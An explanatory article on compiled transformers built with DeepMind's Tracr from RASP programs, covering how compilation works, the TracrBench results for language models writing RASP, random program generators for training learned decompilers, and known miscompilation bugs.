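# Generated programs and learned decompilers for compiled transformers

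## Compiled transformers and why researchers want more of them

A compiled transformer is a small neural network whose weights a compiler has computed from a written program. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. They normally get their weights, the numbers that determine what the network does, through training, in which an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large body of data. Nobody writes down the procedure the network learns or can read it directly from the weights, so the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover it. With a compiled transformer, researchers already know the procedure because they have the program it was compiled from. They use such networks to check interpretability tools and to train other networks that translate weights back into code.

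A circuit is the subset of a trained network's components and connections that carries out a certain task. To test a method for finding circuits, researchers need to run it on a network whose circuit they already know and compare the results. The known correct account of what a network computes is called ground truth, and trained transformers don't come with one. Researchers usually substitute circuits that people have worked out by hand, but those accounts can also be wrong. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, give the example of the "induction head" hypothesis, a well-known explanation of how transformers pick up patterns from the text in front of them. Later tests showed that it needed amending even for small networks built from attention alone. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, still knew of no established way to obtain unique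 or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words in a language model, single letters in the examples below) and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the sequence. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones.

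Attention layers and MLP layers alternate. An attention layer contains one or more attention heads, and only the heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of proportions over all the positions and then mixes what is stored there in those proportions. Written with two matrices, as Lindner and colleagues do it:

```
A      = softmax(x · W_QK · xᵀ)
output = A · x · W_OV
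```

Here `x` is the residual stream at all positions, `W_QK` determines which positions each position takes information from, and `W_OV` determines what a head copies and where in the residual stream it puts the copy. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which matters for counting. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU), and multiplies the result by another matrix.

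### RASP, a language shaped like a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP), a small programming language whose operations correspond to these parts. Recurrent networks, an older design, have a natural counterpart in finite automata, and Weiss and colleagues wanted a comparable abstract model for transformers. A RASP program starts from two sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds further sequences of the same length, along with square grids of true and false values called selectors. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

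Tracr, the compiler that turns RASP programs into weights, uses five operations.

| Operation | What it computes | Example | Transformer part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Compares every item of one sequence (the keys) with every item of another (the queries) and records true or false | Keys [0,1,2], queries [1,2,3], test "less than": rows TFF, TTF, TTT | The attention pattern of a head (`W_QK`) |
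| Aggregate | Averages, for each row of a selector, the values in the selected places | The same selector with [10,20,30] gives [10,15,20] | The copying half of that head (`W_OV`) |
| SelectorWidth | Counts the true entries in each row of a selector | The same selector gives [1,2,3] | An attention head followed by an MLP |
| Map | Applies a function to each item of a sequence | Tripling [0,1,2,3,4] gives [0,3,6,9,12] | An MLP |
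| SequenceMap | Applies a two-input function to a pair of sequences, item by item | [1,2,3] plus [4,5,6] gives [5,7,9] | An MLP |

The original language had the three selector operations and unrestricted item-by-item arithmetic, which Tracr divides into Map and SequenceMap. Accounts differ slightly on which components implement Aggregate. *Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis on recovering programs from compiled weights, assigns it both an attention head and an MLP. In the compiled examples that Lindner and colleagues walk through, the head does the averaging alone and the MLP layer after it is unused.

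Weiss and colleagues tested whether the language tracks what transformers can do. They determined from each program how many layers and heads it should need, then trained ordinary transformers of exactly that size on the same task. Most got above 99.5% accuracy. The program for reversing a string needs two layers with one head each. Networks of that size averaged 99.9%, but accuracy fell to 23.1% with one layer removed. They derived only the architecture from each program, because working out concrete weights was beyond the paper's scope.

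### From program to weights

Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind filled that gap with Tracr, which required a few small restrictions on RASP. Programs may not combine two selectors with "and" or "or", because an attention head has no natural equivalent, though a programmer can usually rewrite the program to avoid the need. Each variable must be labeled as categorical or numerical. Every input must begin with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, because RASP allows a row of a selector to be entirely false, whereas a softmax must always put its weight somewhere. The head puts that weight on BOS when the selector matches no other position.

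The histogram program makes a good running example. It reports, for each token, how often that token occurs in the input, so that "hello" gives [1,1,2,2,1]. In RASP it takes two lines:

```
same_tok = Select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist     = SelectorWidth(same_tok)
```

Tracr first traces the program into a graph with one node per operation. For the histogram program, the graph is a chain from `tokens` to `same_tok` to `hist`.

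Next it works out every value that each variable could take, which is feasible because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length beforehand. For inputs of up to five letters, `hist` gets the values 0 to 5. The list includes every value that can occur, but it may also include some that can't, such as 0 here, since every letter matches at least itself. Each value gets its own dimension of the residual stream, with a label such as `hist=2`. A position where the count is 2 has a 1 in that dimension and a 0 in the other `hist` dimensions, which is called a one-hot encoding. A variable marked as a number instead gets a single dimension that holds its value directly, a format that averages require.

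Tracr then translates each operation separately, using a library of blocks that its designers worked out by hand. A Map over categories becomes a lookup table. A SequenceMap over categories uses one hidden unit for each pair of values i and j. The unit computes ReLU(xᵢ + yⱼ − 1), which is 1 if both values are present and 0 otherwise, and a lookup table follows. For functions of numbers, the first MLP layer sorts the input into bins and the second returns the right output for each bin. A Select becomes a matrix that gives a score of 1 to every pair of values that passes the test. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 by default, which makes the softmax nearly all-or-nothing. If a row selects k positions, each gets close to 1/k of the attention, and the other positions get almost none.

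Tracr then has to assemble the blocks into a network. Every block has to come after the blocks it depends on, and attention and MLP layers have to alternate. Tracr measures the longest path from the input to each node, places the blocks accordingly, and merges those that can run in parallel. Finding the smallest possible network would be a hard optimization problem, so Tracr uses rules of thumb, and the result is correct but sometimes larger than necessary. Until this point, the model is in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension is still labeled. Tracr finally converts it to ordinary weight matrices for a standard transformer, without the normalization step that most transformers include. According to DeepMind's documentation, the compiler computes these weights directly, with no gradient descent.

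### Counting the letters of "hello"

When the compiled histogram network runs on "hello", its attention head compares each letter with every letter and produces this pattern:

```
     h  e  l  l  o
h    1  0  0  0  0
e    0  1  0  0  0
l    0  0  1  1  0
l    0  0  1  1  0
o    0  0  0  0  1
```

Adding up each row would give the count, but an attention head cannot do this because the softmax makes the shares in every row total 1, however many matches it has. Tracr gets round this by making every position select the BOS token as well as its real matches. A letter with w matches then splits its attention equally among w + 1 positions, giving each a share of 1/(1 + w). The head copies only from the dimension that marks BOS, which holds a 1 at the BOS position and a 0 everywhere else. Its output is therefore the share given to BOS, 1/(1 + w), from which the count w can be recovered.

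| | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches (w) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Output of the attention head, 1/(1 + w) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Dimension that the MLP sets to 1 | `hist=1` | `hist=1` | `hist=2` | `hist=2` | `hist=1` |

The MLP has to turn the fraction x back into a count, w = 1/x − 1. Only a few fractions can occur, so it sorts them into bins. In the weights Baker displays, the first layer multiplies the fraction by 100 and subtracts a series of thresholds running from about 15 to 75. The threshold of 75 is halfway between 50 and 100, the scaled values for one match and for none. After the ReLU, the second layer combines the results with alternating plus and minus signs so that everything cancels except the dimension for the correct count. The MLP also clears the stray value that the head left at the BOS position.

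Training can also produce this seemingly contrived solution. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head on the histogram task with a BOS token, supervising only its answers. It reached 100% accuracy, and its attention pattern closely matched the compiled one, including at the first position.

For sorting, by contrast, the RASP program needs two layers, but networks with one layer still averaged 99.0%, against 99.8% for the full size. Their attention was spread fairly evenly over the whole input. They seem to have taken advantage of the small alphabet by counting each letter and using the counts to work out which letter belongs at each position, much like bucket sort. An investigator who assumed that they used the obvious algorithm for the task would have described them wrongly, which is one reason to want networks whose algorithm is already known.

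### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

Most compiled weights are zero, and the nonzero ones are labeled. One example in *Tracr* computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Of the 14 dimensions in its residual stream, twelve encode the input, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds the running fraction. Someone with the list of labels can follow the whole computation by reading the values written to the last two dimensions.

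*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) describes the weights of compiled transformers as very sparse and those of trained transformers as dense and unstructured. Trained networks can also represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Tracr instead reserves separate space for every variable in every layer, even if only one layer uses it. Tracr's models are also small, usually with only one or two attention heads, according to *InterpBench* (2024), a benchmark built largely from retrained versions of compiled models. Compressing or retraining compiled models makes them more like trained ones, but it also makes it less certain what the new weights compute.

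A good score on compiled models is limited evidence that a tool will work on trained ones. The tool could do well only because each variable in a compiled model lies along its own axis, and Lindner and colleagues advise treating such tests as "a minimum bar". A bad score is not quite conclusive either, since a method might depend on properties that only trained networks have. RASP is also limited in what it can express, because its programs return one definite output sequence, while a language model returns probabilities for the next token. Many of a language model's circuits only make some tokens slightly more or less likely. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

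Even a minimum test of interpretability methods is useful, because there was none before. Lindner and colleagues report that Conmy and colleagues used Tracr models in 2023 to test a method that finds circuits automatically.

### Too few programs

Compiled transformers are made from RASP programs, and at first people had written very few. The example library that DeepMind distributes with Tracr contains 15 functions, which measure length, reverse, count, sort, detect patterns and check parentheses. Three of them are versions of sorting, and one is only a helper for building other programs. Testing a circuit finder on all 15 therefore covers only a small set of closely related textbook exercises.

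Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) point out in *TracrBench* that writing more programs by hand is slow. Their own collection, written partly by language models, has 121 programs, which is reasonable for testing a method but far too few for training one. Tan and colleagues wanted to train a single network to find circuits across many cases, but they found that *InterpBench* had too few distinct pairs of model and task and had to add their own.

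Learned decompilers need the most compiled transformers. A learned decompiler is a network that takes another network's weights as input and returns the program those weights were compiled from. Each compiled transformer, with all its matrices, is a single training example. Thurnherr and Riesen found only a few existing pairs of weights and descriptions to learn from, so they produced about 533,000 of their own. Baker estimated in a thesis that around 800,000 were needed. Both projects used a random generator to write the programs.

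## Writing RASP programs with language models

By 2024 language models were good at ordinary programming, so asking them to write RASP programs was an obvious way to address the shortage. Thurnherr and Scheurer did this to create TracrBench, which they presented at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. They objected that randomly generated programs only recombine a few basic operations, are often hard to decipher and don't correspond to realistic algorithms. They wanted programs with a recognizable purpose, such as sorting a list or finding its median.

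TracrBench is a dataset of 121 RASP programs and their compiled transformers. A language model wrote part of the dataset. In a separate test, Thurnherr and Scheurer had language models write 101 of the programs from descriptions.

### The tasks

Thurnherr and Scheurer chose some tasks by hand from algorithms that language models suggested. They took others from work by Michaud and colleagues on turning trained networks into programs. Every task turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Some tasks move items, such as rotating the list to the left or swapping the first and last items. Others count, such as finding how many items are smaller than each item, or check a property of the whole list, such as whether it is a palindrome.

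About 40 of the roughly 100 tasks they list are simpler than that. They apply one function to each item separately, such as squaring it, taking its sine or replacing it with its factorial. RASP does this with a single Map, so the compiled transformer computes the function in an MLP, without using attention. Some tasks are also near-duplicates. Three amount to counting how often each item occurs, two replace each item with its position, and two set small items to zero and differ only in the default threshold. A tool that handles all 121 networks therefore handles far fewer than 121 different mechanisms.

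A later benchmark that draws on these programs has the same imbalance. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labeled the working parts of 84 small networks derived from RASP programs, many of them from TracrBench. They counted 120 MLPs and 43 attention components, an average of about two parts per circuit.

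Thurnherr and Scheurer measure a program's difficulty by the number of RASP functions it uses, counting `tokens` and `indices` as well as operations such as Select. Lines of code would be a misleading measure, because a program can contain a lot of ordinary Python. In their prime checker, for example, a normal Python loop does the arithmetic and one Map applies it to each item. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, typically about 6, and the longest uses 43. The largest compiled transformer has 2.7 million parameters. Sizes grow quickly because Tracr needs a hidden unit for every pair of values in a two-input function.

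### The prompt

The prompt has to teach the model RASP from scratch. It begins with the task, one example of an input and its output, and the required name for the finished function. Then it explains Tracr's five operations, with the syntax of each and a worked example on the list [1, 2, 3, 4]. It next gives the most important parts of Tracr's source code for RASP, so that the model can look up which functions exist and what inputs they take.

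Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote three versions of the prompt, with zero, one and 20 example programs. In all three, they used chain-of-thought prompting, instructing the model to reason before writing code. The model had to restate the task with a new example, write a plan, check the plan against the source code, list any changes, and then write the program.

The prompt also contains a long list of warnings, probably drawn from mistakes in earlier attempts. The model must not make up parameters or call functions from the examples without copying them into its answer. It should avoid the RASP function `Full`, because programs that use it won't compile, and it should use `Aggregate` to move items around, not to average them.

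This prompt contains a mistake in the complete program it includes to show the answer format. The program is meant to replace every item in a list with the largest one. To get the list's length, it applies Python's `len` function to each item, but a single number has no length, so Python would stop with an error. RASP programs usually get the length by selecting every position and counting the selected positions with SelectorWidth. Nobody measured whether the faulty sample lowered the scores.

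Each model had up to five attempts at a task, and one success was enough (best-of-5 sampling). Every attempt started from scratch, so the model never saw error messages from earlier attempts. The sampling temperature was 0.9, which is random enough to make the attempts differ. Best-of-5 scores are higher than single-attempt scores. For example, a model that writes a correct program 13% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts about half of the time.

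### Five checks

The sample task in the prompt is to replace each item with the parity of its index, 0 for even and 1 for odd. The list [5, 5, 5, 5] should become [0, 1, 0, 1]. One line of RASP is enough:

```
index_parity = rasp.Map(lambda i: i % 2, rasp.indices)
```

An attempt counts as correct only if it passes five checks.

1. The program has to load and run without errors. This catches bad syntax, wrong types and invented functions. An answer that called `rasp.Parity`, which doesn't exist, would fail here. The one-line program runs.

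2. Its output has to be right. For every task Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote an ordinary Python function that does the same job, and they compared the two on 1,000 random lists of 1 to 10 items. This catches programs that run but compute something else. A model might, for instance, take the parity of the items instead of their positions, which turns [5, 5, 5, 5] into [1, 1, 1, 1]. On [4, 7, 2, 9] the same wrong program happens to give the right answer, so one test would not be enough. If odd and even numbers are equally common and all ten lengths equally likely, it is right on about one list in ten, mostly lists of one to three items. It has no realistic chance of surviving 1,000.

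3. Tracr's built-in validator has to accept the program. It looks for programs that are valid RASP but that the compiler would not translate faithfully, and the main culprit is averaging. In RASP, Aggregate can turn [10, 20, 30] into [10, 15, 20]. If these values are categories, the compiled network has a dimension for 10, one for 20 and one for 30, but none for 15. If they are numbers, Tracr still can't do it, because it can only average zeros and ones. The parity program doesn't use Aggregate, so there is nothing to object to.

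4. The program has to compile into weights. For a function of two variables the compiler tries every pair of values, including pairs that never occur together in a real input, so errors that no test input triggered can surface at this point. Thurnherr and Scheurer give division by zero as an example. For the parity program and a maximum length of 10, the compiler only has to build a table that sends the ten positions to 0 or 1.

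5. The compiled transformer has to give the same answers as the RASP program on the same 1,000 lists. This catches translation errors that the validator missed. The validator spots averaging by looking for output values that were not in the input, so it can be fooled. The average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, which looks legitimate. The compiled network would put a third of its attention on each of the three values and end up with a tie instead of a 2. The parity network has no such problem. At each position it looks up the index in its table, and it returns [0, 1, 0, 1] for [5, 5, 5, 5].

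### What 1,000 passed tests establish

Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on a fraction p of the lists that the test generator produces. The chance that it passes 1,000 independent tests anyway is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

```
(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003
```

With 95% confidence, the program is wrong on fewer than about 0.3% of such lists. That limit applies to a single program. For 95% confidence about all 121 programs at once, the limit rises to about 0.8% for each.

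Testing on random lists can miss errors because these lists rarely include the interesting cases. In the palindrome task, if items have ten possible values, only one random ten-item list in 100,000 is a palindrome. About 100 of the 1,000 tests have that length, so a program that wrongly rejects every ten-item palindrome but is otherwise correct would pass the whole test about 999 times out of 1,000. The test for reversing a list only if it is already sorted has the same weakness, since long random lists are almost never sorted.

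The tests also provide no evidence about lists of more than ten items. A RASP program can run on a list of any length, but it may not be correct on these longer ones. The compiled transformer can't take them because it has no dimension for an eleventh position.

A compiled transformer accepts a finite number of inputs, so one could in principle prove that it is functionally equivalent to its program by testing them all. There are only 363 inputs with three possible items and a maximum length of five, but about 11 billion with ten possible items and a maximum length of ten. In the larger case, 1,000 tests cover a tiny fraction of the inputs.

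An agreement test also can't detect an error that the reference shares. The prime checker that Thurnherr and Scheurer print as an illustration has a bug. It tries the divisors of n from 2 up to, but not including, n/2. For n = 4 that leaves no divisors to try, so it classifies 4 as prime, as it does 0 and 1. If the Python reference contained the same loop, the two would agree on every test.

An error like that would do limited harm to tests of interpretability tools. The compiled network also treats 4 as a prime, so the program is still a correct account of what the network computes, and only the description of the task is wrong. An error that went undetected in the comparison between the program and its transformer would be worse, because the supposed ground truth would then be false.

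### The exam results

Thurnherr and Scheurer compared the three prompt versions on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Both models did better with examples, so they tested the others, GPT-4o and four of Anthropic's Claude models, only with the 20-example prompt to save compute. GPT-4-turbo did best, writing 57 of the 101 programs correctly. It got 96% right when asked to write the same algorithms in Python.

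| Model, with 20 examples and up to five attempts | Tasks passed | Difficulty-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 56% | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46% | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 0.27 |

The difficulty-weighted score gives more credit for longer programs. If dᵢ is the number of RASP functions in program i, and sᵢ is 1 if the model passed that task and 0 if it didn't, then

```
score = Σ dᵢ·sᵢ / Σ dᵢ
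```

Suppose a model passes the first two of three tasks, which have 3, 5 and 12 RASP functions. Its pass rate is 67%, but its weighted score is (3 + 5)/20 = 0.40, because each task is weighted by its number of functions. Of the models tested, GPT-4o had the highest weighted score, 0.31.

All of these weighted scores are far below the pass rates, so the models succeeded mostly on short programs. Judging by its two scores, the programs GPT-4-turbo failed to write had on average about three times as many RASP functions as those it got right. The ratio was a little over two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed about as many tasks as Claude 3 Opus, but harder ones.

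With 101 tasks, chance alone could move a pass rate of 56% by about ten points in either direction, so GPT-4-turbo's lead over the Claude models is weak evidence at best that it writes RASP better. The gap between RASP and Python pass rates is much too large to be due to chance.

### Who wrote the dataset

Thurnherr and Scheurer used an earlier model, the January 2024 preview of GPT-4, to help build the dataset. They gave it all 121 tasks, ran its programs through the five checks and reviewed them by hand. Of these programs, 49 were correct. People wrote the other 72, about 60% of the suite. Thurnherr and Scheurer then set aside 20 programs as examples for the prompt and used the remaining 101 as the test set.

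The 49 and the 57 are results for different models on different sets of tasks. The dataset was already complete without the 57 programs that GPT-4-turbo got right in the exam.

For a suite of this size, having the preview model write 49 programs saved only a modest amount of work. Someone still had to choose each task, describe it, write the Python reference and inspect the result.

Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the dataset for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, partly because a method tuned on compiled weights could come to depend on their sparsity. Other researchers have since used the programs to retrain models. *InterpBench* gained 59 models this way, and in 2026 Tan and colleagues retrained models for 30 candidate tasks and kept the 8 that passed their reconstruction check.

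### Why RASP was hard, and whether it still is

Thurnherr and Scheurer think the models did badly because their training data contained very little RASP. The Python result partly supports this. GPT-4-turbo could evidently solve nearly all of the tasks in Python, so most of its difficulty must have come from RASP rather than from the tasks.

Models have had similar trouble with other rare languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 problems in five deliberately odd programming languages, which are 340 to more than 60,000 times rarer on GitHub than Python. Models solved all 80 problems in mainstream languages but scored at most 11.2% in the odd ones. Adding examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points. Examples helped more with RASP, perhaps because Tracr's version of RASP is a Python library, so a model that knows Python mainly has to learn to combine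 a few functions.

Besides being rare, RASP is a strange language to think in. A Python programmer can sort a list with one built-in command or a short loop. A RASP program can't loop over the items, so someone who has only sorted lists in ordinary languages has to work out a new method. The program can count, for each item, how many others are smaller. For [30, 10, 20] the counts are 2, 0 and 1, which are the items' positions in the sorted list. A second selector then moves each item to its position. Equal items would land in the same place, so the program first adds a tiny amount to each item, depending on its index.

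The comparison with Python therefore changes both how familiar the language is and how long and roundabout the solution has to be. Length alone could account for much of the pattern in the failures. If a model got each RASP call right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would write a correct 6-call program about half the time and a correct 43-call program about 1% of the time. RASP's rarity could also lower the success rate per call, so both explanations could be true. Training a model on many RASP programs and repeating the exam would be one way to separate them, but Thurnherr and Scheurer did not do this.

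They also predicted that the limitation would fade as models improved. The best evidence on this again comes from the odd languages. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the *EsoLang-Bench* problems in four of the five languages to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. The agents could test their code as often as they liked before submitting it, and had three submissions per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Weaker agents still did poorly, with Claude Haiku 4.5 solving 24.7%.

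The strongest agents often used programs to generate code in unusual languages instead of writing it directly. For Brainfuck, a language with only a few single-character commands, they wrote the generators in Python. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 solved problems out of 80 to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. These models had therefore become good at building tools and testing the output, rather than fluent in Brainfuck. Written advice about this strategy hardly helped the weaker agents, but a small library of working helper code took Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 solved problems to 64.

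The models in the 2024 exam couldn't run their programs, got no error messages, and had to copy out any helper function from the examples that they wanted to use. An agent that can run the five checks and read the errors would have a much easier task, even if it knew no more RASP than GPT-4-turbo did.

The only published scores on the 101 tasks appear to be those of the 2024 models. The forecast has probably come true, given how well agents now handle languages at least as awkward as RASP. No one appears to have published a larger collection of RASP programs written by language models, and some researchers still write their own. For *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised six different algorithms by hand for checking whether a list of numbers is a permutation. They may have done so more because their requirements were exact than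 because models couldn't have done it.

If current models can write RASP on request, the remaining work is to choose varied tasks and write a Python function that defines the right answer for each. A model could do both, but if it misread a task, it could make the same mistake in the RASP program and the Python function, and all five checks would pass.

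## Generating programs at random by the hundred thousand

A random generator combines RASP operations until they form a valid program, and Tracr compiles that program into a transformer. The generator isn't given a task, so the program can't implement one incorrectly. A decompiler can learn from the program and its transformer even if nobody has described what the program is for or written a Python function that defines the right answers.

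Thurnherr and Riesen used 533,000 programs, too many to write individually for specified tasks. At GPT-4-turbo's pass rate of 56%, a dataset of that size would have required about 940,000 different tasks, each with its own description and reference function. Sun and Toneva list two benchmark suites of RASP programs, TracrBench with 121 and InterpBench with 86, which overlap so much that together they contain only about 150 different programs.

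### Why so many

A network can need many examples to learn to read another network's weights, even when the question is simple. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, trained small recurrent networks to recognize either any string of a's or only strings with an even number of a's. A second network had to tell from the weights which pattern each one had learned. Its mean squared error was 0.72 after 60,000 networks, 0.08 after 120,000 and 0.008 after 640,000.

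A decompiler has to identify every operation in a program and how the operations connect. If each line has only 20 valid choices, there are 3.2 million possible five-line programs and about 4 quadrillion possible 12-line programs. No dataset can cover them all, so the decompiler has to learn rules that apply to programs it has never seen.

Baker chose the number of programs by trial and error. With 300,000 programs, decompilers of 125 million and 377 million parameters both overfitted, meaning that they kept improving on the training programs but not on new ones. Baker generated another 600,000 and switched to a model with 774 million parameters, which still overfitted slightly. The overfitting eased only when Baker also let the compiled networks take numbers as inputs, which widened the range of possible programs.

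Shuffling the neurons within a layer enlarges a dataset of networks and takes less computation. It doesn't change a network's output as long as each neuron's connections move with it. Atkinson used up to 400 shuffled copies per original to train a network that takes the weights of image classifiers as input. The share of cases in which the right class was among its ten best guesses, out of 1,000 classes, rose from 47% to 86%. But a shuffled copy has the same program as its original, so shuffling doesn't give a decompiler any new programs to learn from.

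### A pool that grows and then shrinks

Thurnherr and Riesen's generator keeps a pool of variables that the next line may use. The pool starts with only `tokens` and `indices`. The generator then repeats three steps.

1. It picks one of the five RASP operations at random. Some are likelier than others, in proportion to how often they appear in a collection of hand-written programs.

2. It fills each input of that operation with a random variable of the right type. Aggregate, for example, needs a selector and a sequence. Functions such as "subtract 1" and comparisons such as "less than" come from separate fixed lists. If the pool has nothing suitable, the generator picks a different operation, and if none of the five fits, it starts a new program.

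3. It adds the result to the pool as a new variable.

During the growing phase, variables stay in the pool after a line has used them, so the pool gains one variable per line and later lines can reuse earlier results. Once the pool has gained more than a set number of variables, the shrinking phase begins, and each line removes the variables it uses. Select, Aggregate and SequenceMap normally take two variables and return one, so the pool shrinks until a single variable is left, which becomes the program's output.

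Here is a five-line program traced by hand, with the shrinking phase set to begin once the pool has more than one new variable.

| Line | Pool afterwards | Value for "hello" |
|---|---|---|
| `v1 = Select(tokens, tokens, ==)` | `tokens`, `indices`, `v1` | Grid of matching letters |
| `v2 = SelectorWidth(v1)` | `tokens`, `indices`, `v2` | [1,1,2,2,1] |
| `v3 = Map(x - 1, v2)` | `tokens`, `indices`, `v3` | [0,0,1,1,0] |
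| `v4 = Select(indices, v3, ==)` | `tokens`, `v4` | Grid with one true entry per row |
| `v5 = Aggregate(v4, tokens)` | `v5` | [h,h,e,e,h] |

A draw of Aggregate or SelectorWidth on the first line would have failed the type check, because the pool had no selector yet. The second line adds the second new variable, which starts the shrinking phase, so `v1` leaves the pool immediately. The finished program counts how often each letter occurs, subtracts one, and fetches the letter at that position. It is valid and Tracr can compile it, but it has no obvious use.

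In the shrinking phase, a variable leaves the pool only when a line uses it, so every line feeds into the output, as do both `tokens` and `indices`. The algorithm as published therefore cannot produce some good programs, such as the histogram program, which uses only `tokens`.

### Baker's generator

A year earlier, Baker had built a generator with no shrinking phase. It adds a set number of lines, and each line can use any variable defined so far. It also keeps numbers and text apart, because the same operation can do different things to them. For example, 1 + 1 is 2, but "1" + "1" is "11".

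Left to choose evenly among all variables, such a generator would produce many short side branches. Baker's favors recent variables, with these weights:

```
w_n = 2·w_(n−1) − w_(n−2) + 1
```

The thesis calls this a geometric sequence, but in a geometric sequence each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. Rearranging the formula shows something else:

```
w_n − w_(n−1) = (w_(n−1) − w_(n−2)) + 1
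```

Each increase is one larger than the last, so the weights grow quadratically. For instance, starting values of 0 and 1 give weights of 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, or n(n + 1)/2. With these weights and n variables to choose from, the newest variable has a 3/(n + 2) probability of being chosen, which is 43% for five variables and 18% for 15. If the weights doubled each time, the newest variable would always have a probability above half, and most programs would be close to a single long chain. Quadratic growth leaves older variables a realistic chance of being chosen, so programs can branch and join again.

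When all the lines are in place, the generator finds the longest chain of operations starting from the inputs and makes the variable at its end the output. It then deletes every line that this output doesn't depend on. This leaves programs about 30% shorter than the target on average, so the generator discards those that are too short and tries again. Generating a finished program takes about 10 milliseconds, including retries.

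### Programs that Tracr compiles wrongly

The GitHub user langosco, in *RASP validator fails for some programs*, shows what goes wrong when a program averages categories. The program should compute a running sum:

```
before = Select(indices, indices, <=)
means  = Aggregate(before, tokens)
sums   = SequenceMap(x * y, means, indices + 1)
```

The program averages all the tokens so far and multiplies the average by their number. For [3, 2, 1, 1] the program correctly returns [3, 5, 6, 7], but the compiled network returns [3, 4, 3, 4]. The network has no dimension for an average such as 2.5, so it can only store a share of each token.

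| Tokens so far | 3 | 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Stored in the network | All 3 | Half 3, half 2 | A third each of 3, 2 and 1 | A quarter 3, a quarter 2, half 1 |
| After multiplying | All 3 | Half 6, half 4 | A third each of 9, 6 and 3 | A quarter 12, a quarter 8, half 4 |
| Network's answer | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Correct sum | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

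The network outputs the value with the largest share, which in both ties here was the smallest value. Tracr's validator reported no problems when langosco ran it on this program.

In *Invalid compilation caused by categorical Aggregate with default=None*, langosco describes a second fault, which affects programs that chain several Aggregates. When a row of a selector is empty, RASP returns `None`, its marker for a missing value, and passes it on unchanged. The compiled network probably turns it into a zero, which later operations treat as an ordinary value. In one example, the program returns [2, 3, None, None] and the network returns [2, 3, 0, 1]. Another mismatch was only an approximation error in an MLP, and a higher precision setting fixed it. DeepMind archived the Tracr repository in April 2025, so any faults that remained then are still in the official version.

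A decompiler trained on such networks would learn to return the running-sum program for weights that don't compute a running sum.

### The filters

Thurnherr and Riesen ran each program on test inputs and through the validator, and kept only those that passed every check. Most of their filters deal with limitations of Tracr, and the others keep the data small enough for the decompiler.

| Discarded | Reason |
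|---|---|
| Programs that make Tracr stop with an error | There are no weights to learn from |
| Averages over non-categorical values with a selector that picks more than one position | Tracr compiles them incorrectly |
| More than two SequenceMaps | Compiling can take minutes instead of less than a second |
| More than 15 lines | The decompiler's output is limited to 60 tokens, at four per line |
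| The largest tenth of the compiled networks | Large networks would require a larger decompiler |

SequenceMap is slow because Tracr has to work through all the pairs of values. If combining two variables with ten values each gives 100 different results, a SequenceMap that combines two such results has to handle 10,000 pairs. This growth also makes some networks enormous.

A program of 30 lines took about 0.2 seconds to compile on average, but some took 15 seconds and others never finished or ran out of memory. Baker's script therefore stopped compiling a program once it had taken longer than 60% of the earlier ones. This limit adapted to any machine and program length, but it discarded roughly 40% of the programs. On a computer running 12 threads, the whole process produced 55 pairs of programs and weights per second. At that rate, 800,000 pairs take about four hours.

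Thurnherr found that the filters rejected most of the generated programs and worried that the rest covered too little of the range of possible programs. The filters reject some kinds of programs more than others. SequenceMap is the only operation that combines two sequences item by item, so the filters remove programs with a lot of arithmetic. They also remove programs whose variables can take many different values, because these compile slowly or into large networks. The generator drew its operations in the same proportions as hand-written code, but the surviving programs may not match them.

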